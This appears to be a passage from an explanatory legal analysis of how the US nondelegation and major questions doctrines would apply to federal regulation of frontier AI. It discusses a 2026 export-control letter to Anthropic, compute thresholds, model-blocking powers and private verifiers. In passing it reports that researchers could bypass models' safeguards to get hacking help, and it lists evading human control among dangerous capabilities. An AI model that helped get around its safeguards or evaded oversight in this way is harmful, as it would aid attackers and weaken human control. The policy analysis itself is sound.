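# The nondelegation doctrine and US regulation of frontier AI

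## What the doctrine forbids and how federal courts apply it

The nondelegation doctrine is the rule of US constitutional law that Congress may not transfer its legislative power to another body. It rests on the opening of Article I of the Constitution, which gives Congress all federal legislative power. Federal agencies may still write binding rules, on subjects from air pollution to broadcasting, because courts treat most rulemaking as carrying out a statute, which is executive work. The doctrine applies when Congress has left so much undecided that the agency is in effect writing the law.

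Frontier models are the most advanced general-purpose AI models, and lawmakers mostly define them by how much computing power developers used to train them. Any computing threshold Congress sets will soon be outdated, as will any list of dangerous capabilities or required tests, so Congress has a reason to let an agency set and revise them. No court appears to have decided how much of that choice Congress may delegate. The guidance comes from cases about tariffs, oil, smog and telephone bills, so we can only predict how courts would apply the doctrine to AI.

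### Why Congress may give discretion at all

Congress has given the executive room for judgment since its first year. Justice Brett Kavanaugh collected examples in his concurrence in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court's fullest recent treatment of the subject. In 1789 Congress ordered pensions for wounded veterans under whatever regulations the President might direct. In 1794 it let the President impose embargoes whenever he thought public safety required them. Kavanaugh argues that a President who fills in details Congress left open is using his own power to execute the laws, as long as Congress has given him some guidance.

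Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 1989 that the limit on delegation is a question of degree, because no statute can be entirely precise and some policy judgment always falls to the people who apply it. His extreme example was Congress voting all its power to the President and adjourning permanently, which everyone agrees would be unconstitutional.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, the doctrine's main advocate on the present Court, stresses accountability. Voters can punish members of Congress for a bad law, but if Congress leaves the hard choice to an agency, its members can take credit for the goal and blame the agency for the resulting burdens.

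### The intelligible principle

Courts separate discretion from legislative power with a test that dates from *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928). Congress had fixed tariff rates and let the President change them by up to 50 percent to equalize production costs between the United States and competing countries. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, writing for a unanimous Court, upheld the arrangement because Congress had laid down an "intelligible principle" that the President had to follow. As Gorsuch has since pointed out, the President could change a rate only within numerical bounds and only after finding particular facts. The Court has since applied Taft's phrase to statutes with much looser limits.

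The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutory grants under the doctrine, both in 1935 and both from the same New Deal law, the National Industrial Recovery Act. The grant in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* covered a narrow subject, letting the President ban shipments of certain petroleum products, but Congress gave no criterion for when or why he should. The grant in *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* let him approve "codes of fair competition" for trades and industries across the country. Congress did give the codes a purpose, the recovery and expansion of the economy, but it was so broad that it ruled out almost nothing.

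In later cases, the Court turned Taft's phrase into a test judges can apply. *American Power & Light Co. v. SEC* (1946) concerned the Securities and Exchange Commission's power to prevent corporate structures that "unfairly or inequitably" distributed voting power among security holders. The Court asked whether Congress had made clear both the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority, and it upheld the power. In *OPP Cotton Mills* (1941), the Court had already asked whether the courts and the public could tell if the agency had followed the law.

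*Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) added a sliding scale. Congress can give little guidance when an agency defines a "country elevator" for storing grain, but must give more when the agency's rules will affect the entire national economy. A licensing regime for frontier models would probably require guidance toward the higher end of the scale. Even there, the requirement is not very demanding. In *Whitman*, the Court upheld a power to set national air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health", which Scalia's opinion read as neither lower nor higher than necessary. The Court has also accepted grants of power to regulate in the "public interest" and to set "just and reasonable" rates, each time reading the phrase in light of the whole statute.

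### Gundy and the rival test

In *Gundy v. United States* (2019) the Court came close to abandoning this approach. Congress had let the Attorney General specify how a federal registration law applied to sex offenders convicted before its passage. Four justices read the grant as an instruction to register those people as soon as feasible, and upheld it. Justice Samuel Alito cast the fifth vote to uphold it but said he would reconsider the Court's approach if a majority were willing. Gorsuch dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas. Kavanaugh took no part, but he showed interest in Gorsuch's view later that year.

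Gorsuch's alternative would require Congress itself to make the policy choices that govern private conduct. Congress could then let the executive "fill up the details", or make a rule take effect when the executive finds a stated fact. It could also assign the executive non-legislative work, much of it in foreign affairs. The difference for AI could be large. Under Gorsuch's test, an agency could presumably determine whether a model has a capability that Congress has named as dangerous. If the agency decided for itself which capabilities count as dangerous, its decision would be much more open to challenge, though the intelligible-principle test might well allow it if Congress gave some guidance.

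### FCC v. Consumers' Research

Many people expected a case about a charge on phone bills to settle the matter. Since 1934 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has had the task of making communications service available to all Americans at reasonable charges, a goal known as universal service. In 1996 Congress required carriers to pay into a fund that subsidizes service for low-income customers, rural and other high-cost areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals, but it set no rate. Each quarter the FCC divides the fund's projected expenses by the carriers' projected revenues, and every carrier pays the resulting percentage of its own projected revenue. At 25 percent, a carrier that expects $100 million in revenue owes $25 million, which it may recover from its customers.

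Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, challenged the 25.2 percent rate for the first quarter of 2022 along with a carrier and several consumers, and they asked for a rate of zero. The full Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for them, reasoning that the combination of Congress's broad grant of authority to the FCC and the FCC's reliance on a private administrator was unconstitutional. In June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, holding that the grant to the FCC was valid and that the administrator only gave advice.

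Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, first rejected the argument that a law raising revenue must contain a number, such as a tax rate or a cap. The Court had refused to make a special rule for taxes in *Hampton* and again in 1989. Such a rule would also threaten the statutes that fund the Federal Reserve Board and federal deposit insurance, which contain no such number. And a number might not limit the agency at all. A law letting the FCC collect any amount up to $5 trillion would pass the challengers' test, while a law that set tight limits in words would fail it.

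The statute's qualitative limit was that contributions must be "sufficient" to support universal service. The challengers read this only as a minimum, which would let the FCC raise as much more as it liked. Kagan answered that the word also sets a maximum. A friend asked to order sufficient food for five people has not followed instructions if they order 500 boxes of pizza. Likewise, the FCC would break the law if it collected twice what the programs needed.

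A ceiling set at what is "sufficient" constrains the FCC only if the statute also limits what the money is for. If the FCC could define universal service however it liked, it could always justify collecting more. Kagan found the necessary limits in the statute's lists of beneficiaries and criteria. The FCC may subsidize a service only if it is essential to education, public health or public safety, a substantial majority of residential customers already subscribe to it, and it can be offered at affordable rates.

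Congress had also described universal service as an "evolving level" of service, which the FCC was to update as technology advanced. This part of the opinion is the most relevant to AI regulation. The challengers argued that the provision let the FCC redefine the program at will. Kagan thought such a provision was almost inevitable, since a fixed definition would have left the country subsidizing landlines. She saw no constitutional problem as long as the criteria stayed the same while the services changed. She also accepted the FCC's power to adopt "additional principles," because those principles had to be consistent with the rest of the statute.

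Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Alito, argued that the grant failed even the existing test, and he did not ask the Court to adopt his own test from *Gundy*. He considered the contributions a tax, and as far as he could tell the Court had never let an agency tax domestically unless Congress had set the rate, though he allowed that a cap might be enough. He also noted that carriers paid less than 4 percent of the relevant revenue in 1998 and nearly 37 percent in 2025. Part of that rise came from shrinking telephone revenue, but spending had also nearly doubled after inflation. Kagan replied that several programs were barely running in 1998, and that since 1999 the charges had gone from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion in constant dollars.

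Gorsuch's better argument was about the text. Congress told the FCC to "consider the extent to which" a service meets the criteria, and since 1997 the FCC had read this as not requiring a service to meet all of them. Kagan read every criterion as mandatory, relying on the statute's structure and the government's assurances at oral argument. Gorsuch accused the majority of rewriting the law to save it, and he seems to be right about the ordinary meaning of "consider." The FCC kept its fund but was left with less power than it had claimed for decades. The majority also declined to rule on two provisions for "advanced" and "additional" services, to which the criteria do not apply, because the challengers had not attacked them specifically.

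The dissent gives drafters reason to doubt that wording upheld in one statute will be upheld in another. "Public interest" gave enough guidance for broadcast licensing, where the government was dividing up limited spectrum, but in 1974 the Court found the same words inadequate when the FCC used them to raise revenue. "Just and reasonable" has a long common-law history for utility rates and may mean very little elsewhere. The majority also insisted that such phrases be read in context. A post on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, Notice & Comment, predicts that lower courts will develop this point further, along with the sliding scale from *Whitman*.

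### The 2026 decisions

Neither of the Court's major separation-of-powers decisions of 2026 changed the test. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six justices held that a 1977 emergency-powers statute did not authorize the President to impose tariffs. Gorsuch had raised delegation at argument, asking what would stop Congress from "just abdicating all responsibility", as Root (2026) recounts in *In Tariffs Dissent, Clarence Thomas Embraced a Dangerous Theory of Executive Power*. But the majority decided only what Congress had authorized and did not address what it could have authorized. Roberts, Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett relied partly on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization for powers of great significance. The three liberal justices thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough.

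In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal at will, and they overruled the 1935 precedent that had allowed it. Gorsuch discussed the consequences for delegation in a concurrence, which the law firm Epstein Becker Green analyzed in *What the Most Important Separate Opinion of the October 2025 Term Means*. He argued that Congress gave such commissions sweeping powers partly because the President would not control them, and that they still have those powers now that he does. Congress granted the powers by simple majorities, but a President who enjoys them will veto any bill to take them back, so recovering them may require two-thirds of both houses. Gorsuch concluded that the Court would have to act, and he invited litigants to bring the cases.

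### Nearly dead, or due to revive?

One reason to write the doctrine off is that the Supreme Court has used it to invalidate legislation only twice, both times more than ninety years ago. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) called the doctrine "remarkably lax". That case was the best chance in a generation to tighten it, but the Court did not do so, and Roberts, who had joined Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy*, was in the majority. Kavanaugh saw little need for a stricter test because courts now apply the major questions doctrine and, since *Loper Bright* (2024), no longer defer to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. When a grant of power looks too broad, a court can usually find a narrower reading and uphold that.

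The case for revival is that three justices would have struck down a long-standing national program even under the existing lenient test. All nine accept that broader power requires more guidance, so a future majority could demand more guidance without overruling precedent. The provisions that Kagan left undecided can still be challenged. If Gorsuch is right that Congress made broad grants of power on the understanding that independent officials would hold it, *Slaughter* also removed a reason for tolerating those grants.

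Two more votes to revive the doctrine will be hard to find, and *Slaughter* may have made Kavanaugh's harder to win. In 2025 he proposed two ways to address broad grants of power to independent agencies: let the President fire the agencies' heads, or apply a stricter nondelegation test to the grants. The Court has now adopted the first. Kavanaugh and Gorsuch also accept looser limits in foreign affairs, where the President has powers of his own, and Kavanaugh accepts them in national security too. Those looser limits might help a frontier AI law aimed at foreign threats, but it is unclear how far they would apply to safety rules for American developers. A federal AI statute with a stated purpose and real limits is therefore likely to survive for now, and tighter drafting would be an easy way to guard against a change on the Court.

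### Questions to ask of any grant

1. What has Congress itself decided? A reader should be able to find in the text the harm that the agency must prevent and the circumstances in which it may act.
2. What is the agency forbidden to do, however useful it might seem?
3. Does the standard limit the agency from above as well as from below? "Requisite" and "sufficient" do, on the Court's reading. "At least" does not.
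4. Do the terms inside the standard have fixed content? A duty to impose "sufficient" safeguards means little if the agency also decides what they must be sufficient for.
5. How much of the economy does the power reach, and has the guidance grown with it?
6. Must the agency find that each criterion is met, or only consider it? Kagan treated "consider" as mandatory in 2025, but a drafter who wants that result should write "find".
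7. If the agency may update a definition or threshold, which criteria stay the same when it does?
8. Does a borrowed phrase have a settled meaning in this field, or only in the one it came from?
9. Could a court tell from the agency's stated reasons that it had disobeyed?
10. Would the grant survive Gorsuch's test? If the agency is only finding facts and filling in details under a policy that Congress chose, it probably would.

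## Giving a federal agency power over frontier models

An agency can issue a binding rule only if a statute authorizes it. The agency can rely on an existing statute, usually one passed for another purpose, or Congress can pass a new one. Using existing law is quicker, and both the Biden and second Trump administrations turned to it for frontier AI. But challengers can then argue that Congress did not grant the power in the old statute, which is a simpler objection than arguing under the nondelegation doctrine that Congress could not grant it.

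### Old statutes, new uses

Under *Chevron*, a 1984 decision, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, which gave agencies the advantage in disputes over what powers Congress had granted them. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* in 2024. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

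*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Institute for Law & AI, 2024) describes a dispute about motors that illustrates the difference. A federal energy law authorized the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for any "small electric motor", a term the law defined only loosely. In 2010 the department decided that the term covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were too powerful to be small. The department won because the court found the statute ambiguous and the department's interpretation reasonable. Today the court would probably compare the two definitions and choose the one that fits the statute better.

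If Congress regulated "frontier models" without saying who defines the term in detail, agency definitions would face the same contest. Congress can avoid this by expressly telling an agency to do so. The institute therefore thinks Justice Kagan somewhat overstated the danger in her *Loper Bright* dissent, which listed the rules for AI development among the questions that courts would now control.

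The major questions doctrine further weakens the agency's case when the stakes are high. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on an old provision of the Clean Air Act, previously used to make individual plants run more cleanly, to push electricity generation from coal toward gas and renewables. Six justices held that a power of such economic and political significance needed "clear congressional authorization", and that a vague phrase in a seldom-used provision did not supply it. They counted it against the agency that the power was new and that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact something similar.

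A ruling against an agency on these grounds disrupts much less law than a nondelegation ruling. Striking down a delegation removes part of an Act of Congress, and perhaps decades of rules made under it. If a court instead finds that the agency misread the Act, it cancels one rule, and Congress can still grant the power later. Between 2021 and 2023, the Supreme Court used major-questions reasoning against a federal eviction moratorium, a workplace vaccine-or-test rule, the EPA's power-plant plan and student-loan forgiveness.

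### The Anthropic export controls

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department wrote to the AI company Anthropic, requiring a license before any foreign person, anywhere, could access its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Officials had heard that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and get help with hacking. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The public got Fable 5 back after 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

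Commerce often sends such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter rested on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation under the Act lets Commerce require licenses for items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The regulation is a poor basis for a rule covering every foreigner, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

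Using a model over the internet also may not be an "export". In 2009, 2011 and 2014 Commerce advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) considers the counterargument that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on large numbers of its answers. But engineers can also reconstruct source code from compiled programs, and Commerce's rules do not treat giving a foreigner a compiled program in the United States as an export.

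Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds a more promising theory in export law, which covers "information necessary" to develop or use controlled items. An answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might therefore itself be controlled technology. That would support blocking dangerous answers, but it would support blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, a point on which the company and the government disagreed. The export rules also exempt widely published software, so they would do little to control open-weight models, which anyone can download. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that the Court's rulings leave only a narrow path to regulating such models.

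Under *West Virginia*, Commerce would have had two problems. It had never used the power this way, and in January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. A pending bill is weaker evidence than a series of rejected ones, but it suggests that many members of Congress thought Commerce lacked the power.

The government's best answer is that courts treat national security differently. *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine*, a *California Law Review* article, explains two reasons Justice Kavanaugh gave for this in his dissent from the 2026 tariff decision, *Learning Resources*. If the major questions doctrine exists to protect against excessive delegation, it should not apply in foreign affairs, where the Court has relaxed the limits on delegation. If it is instead a way of reading statutes in context, that context includes the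 fact that Congress usually grants broader powers in foreign affairs. The 2018 Act also exempts most export decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action, so challengers generally have to show that Commerce went beyond its authority altogether or violated the Constitution.

That might be enough for a narrower order. But only two other justices agreed with Kavanaugh, and the three who applied the doctrine to the tariffs did so even though the tariffs involved foreign affairs. Export controls are probably a stronger case for leniency, since the tariffs were also taxes. In *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, Del Terzo (2026) also considers the doctrine's future far from settled. Still, the government would need two more votes for a reading that is hard to reconcile with Commerce's own past advice. Americans also lost access, and the more Commerce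 uses export law to decide what Americans may use, the less it can rely on deference in foreign affairs.

No court seems to have settled the point. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded the 2018 Act. The return of the models may prevent a ruling on the merits.

The episode also affected OpenAI, which limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks after the letter and waited for official approval before a general release. The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. In October the framework was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. This kind of control is hard to test under any of the doctrines, because a company that complies with a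 request has no rule to challenge. Rozenshtein, who called the June letter "standardless", concluded that Congress would have to set standards and a process for any power to switch models off.

### How much discretion to write into a new law

The Institute for Law & AI found that nondelegation, as courts now apply it, has little relevance to the definition of a frontier model. It was more concerned about how broad the agency's power should be. If Congress lets an agency update only a computing threshold, the agency may be unable to respond when computing power stops being a good guide to danger. Export controls on supercomputers had a similar problem in the 1990s. They identified supercomputers by their theoretical operations per second, and the Clinton administration had to keep raising the threshold as ordinary computers improved. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several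 years the controls were ineffective at best.

A very broad grant has a different weakness, which the institute illustrated with a hypothetical licensing law. In the example, Congress tells the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office in Commerce, to define frontier models by a "set of technical conditions" and to update them as needed. The bureau first uses a computing threshold. Ten years later, developers find a way to train highly capable systems with little computing power, so the bureau adds a capabilities test to cover them. The law's wording seems to allow this, but a court inclined against regulation might say that Congress had not clearly authorized licensing for a new and economically important class of systems based on less objective criteria.

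The institute wrote before *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, when it seemed quite possible that the Court would adopt Gorsuch's stricter test. The 2025 decision made that less likely in the near term. The decision also approved an "evolving" definition with fixed criteria, which suggests that Congress can leave the technical measure open if it specifies the measure's purpose.

The decision did not make the hypothetical law any less vulnerable to a major questions challenge. It would help a great deal to add a short clause letting the agency define covered models by training computation, tested capabilities or any other technical measure of the listed dangers. More recent work at the institute under the name "radical optionality" also favors keeping policy flexible while AI's course is uncertain.

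### Four ways to update a compute threshold

Lawmakers have tried several ways to keep a threshold current. The newest is in the FRONTIER Act (2026), a House bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July and led with Representative Lori Trahan. The others are in a federal executive order and two California bills. All four start with a threshold of 10^26 operations of training computation.

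| Measure | What the text fixes | What officials may change |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023; Trump revoked it in 2025) | A general description of dangerous models, with 10^26 as an interim threshold | Commerce sets and updates the "technical conditions" |
| SB 1047 (2024; Governor Newsom vetoed it) | A cost floor of $100 million for newly trained models | From 2027, a state agency sets the number of operations |
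| SB 53 (2025; California law) | The 10^26 threshold | Nothing, but a state department recommends updates to the legislature each year |
| FRONTIER Act, section 3(f) (July 2026 text) | Starting thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, and criteria for changing them | Commerce may raise the thresholds but not lower them |

Suppose a company trains a model with 3×10^25 operations for $40 million, and tests show that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The model would fall well below the starting threshold in every case.

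Executive Order 14110 gave officials the most discretion to cover the model. The Commerce Department could have lowered the compute threshold or added a capability test. The interim threshold would not have covered the model unless it was trained mainly on biological sequences, for which the limit was only 10^23 operations. But an executive order cannot create new statutory power, so the legal risk depends on what Congress copies from it. A statute that referred only to "technical conditions" would give an agency almost no guidance, and this would be the easiest of the four clauses to challenge. Also enacting the order's list of dangerous capabilities, which included helping with weapons and evading human control, would probably satisfy the intelligible-principle test. The order required only reports, so a law that required licenses would carry a greater major questions risk.

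Under the final text of SB 1047, the agency could have cut the threshold to 10^25 operations and still missed the model, because it cost less than $100 million. The bill would have covered the model if the developer had made it by fine-tuning (further training) a model that was already covered, since 3×10^25 operations just met the minimum for fine-tuning, provided that the fine-tuning cost over $10 million. A May 2024 draft also covered models expected to perform as well as one trained on more than 10^26 operations in 2024, so it might have covered this model regardless of cost. If a federal law used that performance test, judges would decide under *Loper Bright* whether an agency had interpreted it correctly, unless Congress expressly gave the agency that authority. The final bill's approach would be safer because it left the agency only a number to choose, though Congress should still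 say what the number is meant to achieve.

SB 53's updating clause delegates no lawmaking power because it provides only for recommendations, which bind nobody. If the law does not cover a dangerous model, the legislature must amend the law to include it, and the model could be in use for a long time before a new bill passes.

The FRONTIER Act has the best criteria but is no better at covering this model. The July text requires Commerce to set thresholds that include developers and models presenting catastrophic risk and exclude those that do not. It lists factors to consider, such as efficiency gains and training costs. This limits the agency in both directions, much as the word "sufficient" did in *Consumers' Research*. But the same subsection only lets Commerce raise the thresholds, so it can exclude models that do not present catastrophic risk but cannot add small models that become dangerous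 as training gets cheaper. The bill's main duties also apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million. A small company with one $40 million model would be exempt from those duties even if Congress lowered the computing threshold.

There is a case for letting the agency only raise the threshold. Developers can plan around such a rule, Congress keeps the decision to regulate more people, and a company that the agency releases from a duty has little reason to sue. Rep. Trahan's office (2026) described the bill's rulemaking authority as "narrow", which suggests that the sponsors wanted this restraint. Trahan has since published a revised bill without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, and drafters should check its threshold clause before borrowing from the July text. They should also correct the July text's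 cross-references, which cite lettered subsections of a definitions section whose entries are numbered.

Congress could cover the $40 million model with a clause along these lines: "The Under Secretary shall by rule extend this Act to a class of models below the threshold on finding, from published test results, that models in the class can materially contribute to a harm listed in section 2, and shall end the extension when that finding no longer holds." The clause would also have to override the spending and revenue limits. It should answer most of the major questions objection because it expressly authorizes the agency to use a criterion other than computing power. Congress would still choose the harms.

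### The power to block a model

The power to block a model's release is greater than the power to decide which models a law covers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would give Commerce the power to block releases: the revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Granting that power expressly largely defeats the argument that Congress never granted it. Nondelegation then matters more, because halting a product on which a company may have spent billions is near the top of the sliding scale from *Whitman*.

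The July FRONTIER Act handles this well. PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker, reports that it lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit models that pose "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The harm must also occur in one of a few listed ways, such as help with a weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Because Congress has defined the danger and Commerce must determine whether a model poses it, the power would probably pass even Gorsuch's test. "Imminent" is the weak point, because the bill defines it only as "present or impending". The definition of catastrophic risk covers only frontier models, so the emergency power would not reach the $40 million model either.

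The MONITOR Act would require Commerce to approve any advanced model before its release. This would reverse the default, because a developer would have to wait if Commerce did nothing. A licensing law therefore needs to say when Commerce must approve a model as well as when it may refuse, and it needs a deadline. Otherwise the agency could keep a safe model off the market indefinitely without having to justify a refusal.

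Under the SAFE AI Act draft, models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary could block one that seems unacceptably dangerous, as Hashim and colleagues put it. If the enacted text said little more than that, the Secretary would decide both what counts as a danger and how much danger is acceptable. This is more serious because emergency powers to halt a model would start almost at once, while most of the other measures would take 18 months. Commerce could not solve the problem by adopting limits that Congress left out, because *Whitman* held that an agency cannot save an excessive grant of power that way. The Act would therefore have to contain the criteria for an emergency order from the first day.

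The draft's most ambitious clause would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within the Commerce Department, require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim thinks the center could use this clause to effectively ban fully automated AI research. A court might accept modest limits under this wording but doubt that "bounds" clearly authorizes a total ban. If Congress wants to allow a ban, it should say so. It should also give the center a standard for setting the bounds, such as requiring that capabilities grow no faster than developers can test them for the harms listed in the Act.

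## Using private verifiers and technical standards in federal law

Two of the three main AI bills in Congress would have private organizations check frontier models on the government's behalf. The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI developers, while the draft SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators, Hashim and colleagues report. A White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

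The private nondelegation doctrine limits how much government power private organizations may hold. A law usually satisfies it if a public agency supervises the organization and makes the final decision.

### From coal prices to phone bills

In 1935 Congress let coal producers and miners' representatives set maximum working hours for their whole industry. An agreement bound everyone if it was made by companies producing more than two-thirds of the country's coal and the representatives of more than half its miners, and no official had to approve it. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), calling it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". Courts presume that officials are disinterested, but these producers could use the law against their competitors. The Court also relied on the Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause, and lawyers still disagree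 about how much of the decision rests on each ground.

Congress tried again in 1937 with a law that let boards of producers propose minimum coal prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld the law because the producers worked under the commission, which set the prices itself.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) applied the same reasoning to the private company that helps run the phone-subsidy fund. An association of carriers owns the company, so the industry that pays into the fund also estimates how much the fund needs. The Supreme Court still found the company subordinate to the FCC. The FCC appoints its board and approves its budget, and the company may not make policy. Anyone who objects to its decisions can ask the FCC to review them afresh, and only the FCC can set the percentage that carriers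 pay. FCC rules treat the company's projections as approved if the FCC does nothing for 14 days, and the Court did not require closer review. But the company was only estimating costs under policies the FCC had already set, so an agency should not rely on automatic approval for anything more important.

Justice Kagan also rejected the Fifth Circuit's view that the two arrangements were unconstitutional in combination. She explained that one doctrine bars agencies from exercising legislative power and the other bars private parties from exercising government power, so two arrangements that are each lawful do not become unlawful together. A drafter can therefore test the agency's powers and the private body's role separately.

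Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the majority but doubted that a separate private nondelegation doctrine exists. She cited law professor Alexander Volokh, who argues that the ordinary delegation test also covers private recipients of power and that due process addresses the danger of self-interest. On that view, agency supervision would matter less and the private body's conflicts of interest would matter more. No other justice joined her concurrence, so a careful statute should provide for both agency supervision and safeguards against conflicts of interest.

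### Private bodies that investigate and punish

The law is less settled when a private body enforces rules. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 put a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of national rules on doping and track safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any rule consistent with the Act and could not rewrite it. The Fifth Circuit held this arrangement unconstitutional in November 2022. Within weeks, Congress gave the FTC power to change the rules. The Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits later upheld the amended rulemaking system.

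The three courts disagreed about enforcement. The Authority can issue subpoenas, search premises and impose fines, and the FTC reviews a penalty only afterwards. The Fifth Circuit held in 2024 that this gave a private body executive power without enough supervision. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits thought the supervision adequate because the FTC decides each appeal afresh and could write a rule requiring its approval before the Authority acts, although it had not done so.

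In June 2025, three days after *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court vacated the Fifth and Eighth Circuit rulings and told both courts to reconsider. The Sixth Circuit's decision, which the Court had declined to review a year earlier, was unaffected. The Fifth and Eighth Circuits' 2024 opinions are no longer binding, so what those courts did on remand matters to anyone drafting an enforcement clause.

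*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* concerned a more drastic penalty, expulsion. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private body that makes and enforces rules for its industry. It regulates securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Federal law requires nearly all brokers that deal with the public to join FINRA, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. FINRA began a fast-track proceeding to expel Alpine, and an expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it.

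In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that Alpine would probably win its private nondelegation claim. The court barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to seek review had passed. The ruling was preliminary and did not restrict FINRA's other powers. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, but other challenges to FINRA continued in the summer of 2026.

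After *Alpine*, a private body's order to withdraw an AI model is harder to defend than a fine that an agency can later refund, because the developer may lose its customers before the agency reviews the order.

### What the FRONTIER Act lets a verifier do

The FRONTIER Act gives IVOs much less power than FINRA has. The July text, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9925, requires only the largest developers to retain one: those that, with their affiliates, have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, licenses the IVOs and writes the minimum requirements for their assessments. Each applicant proposes its own tests and methods, and the Under Secretary may grant a license only after finding every element of the plan adequate.

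An IVO reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at least every six months. If the IVO recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about them. The IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough. A developer can owe up to $1 million a day for refusing an IVO access or failing to file its responses, but the House text lists no penalty for rejecting a recommendation. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who alone can then halt the model.

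Since an IVO's finding does not bind the developer, the arrangement looks much like the phone fund's and would probably survive a nondelegation challenge. IVOs do have some smaller powers over developers. They can demand any information "reasonably necessary" for an assessment and can choose to report more often than twice a year. But the Under Secretary can regulate how often they report, and if a developer refuses access, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general has to ask a court for a penalty.

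Two phrases in the bill could allow an IVO's recommendations to become binding. An applicant's plan must include a procedure for "prescribing" corrective action, and the Under Secretary's regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". The second phrase may refer only to an IVO's own failings. But if the Under Secretary used it to make IVO recommendations compulsory, private organizations would be giving developers legal orders, and the bill contains no procedure for appealing them. The Under Secretary could order a second assessment or revoke the IVO's license, but neither step would cancel the first finding. Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence: "No recommendation of an IVO shall bind a developer unless the Under Secretary reviews it afresh and adopts it by written order."

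That sentence would also solve another problem. Each IVO must propose a way to keep its tests current, and the bill does not clearly require new approval for every new test. This flexibility is sensible if the findings are advisory, since evaluation methods quickly go out of date. But if the findings were binding, an IVO could change a developer's legal obligations by changing its own test.

### Is "acceptable" mitigation a usable standard?

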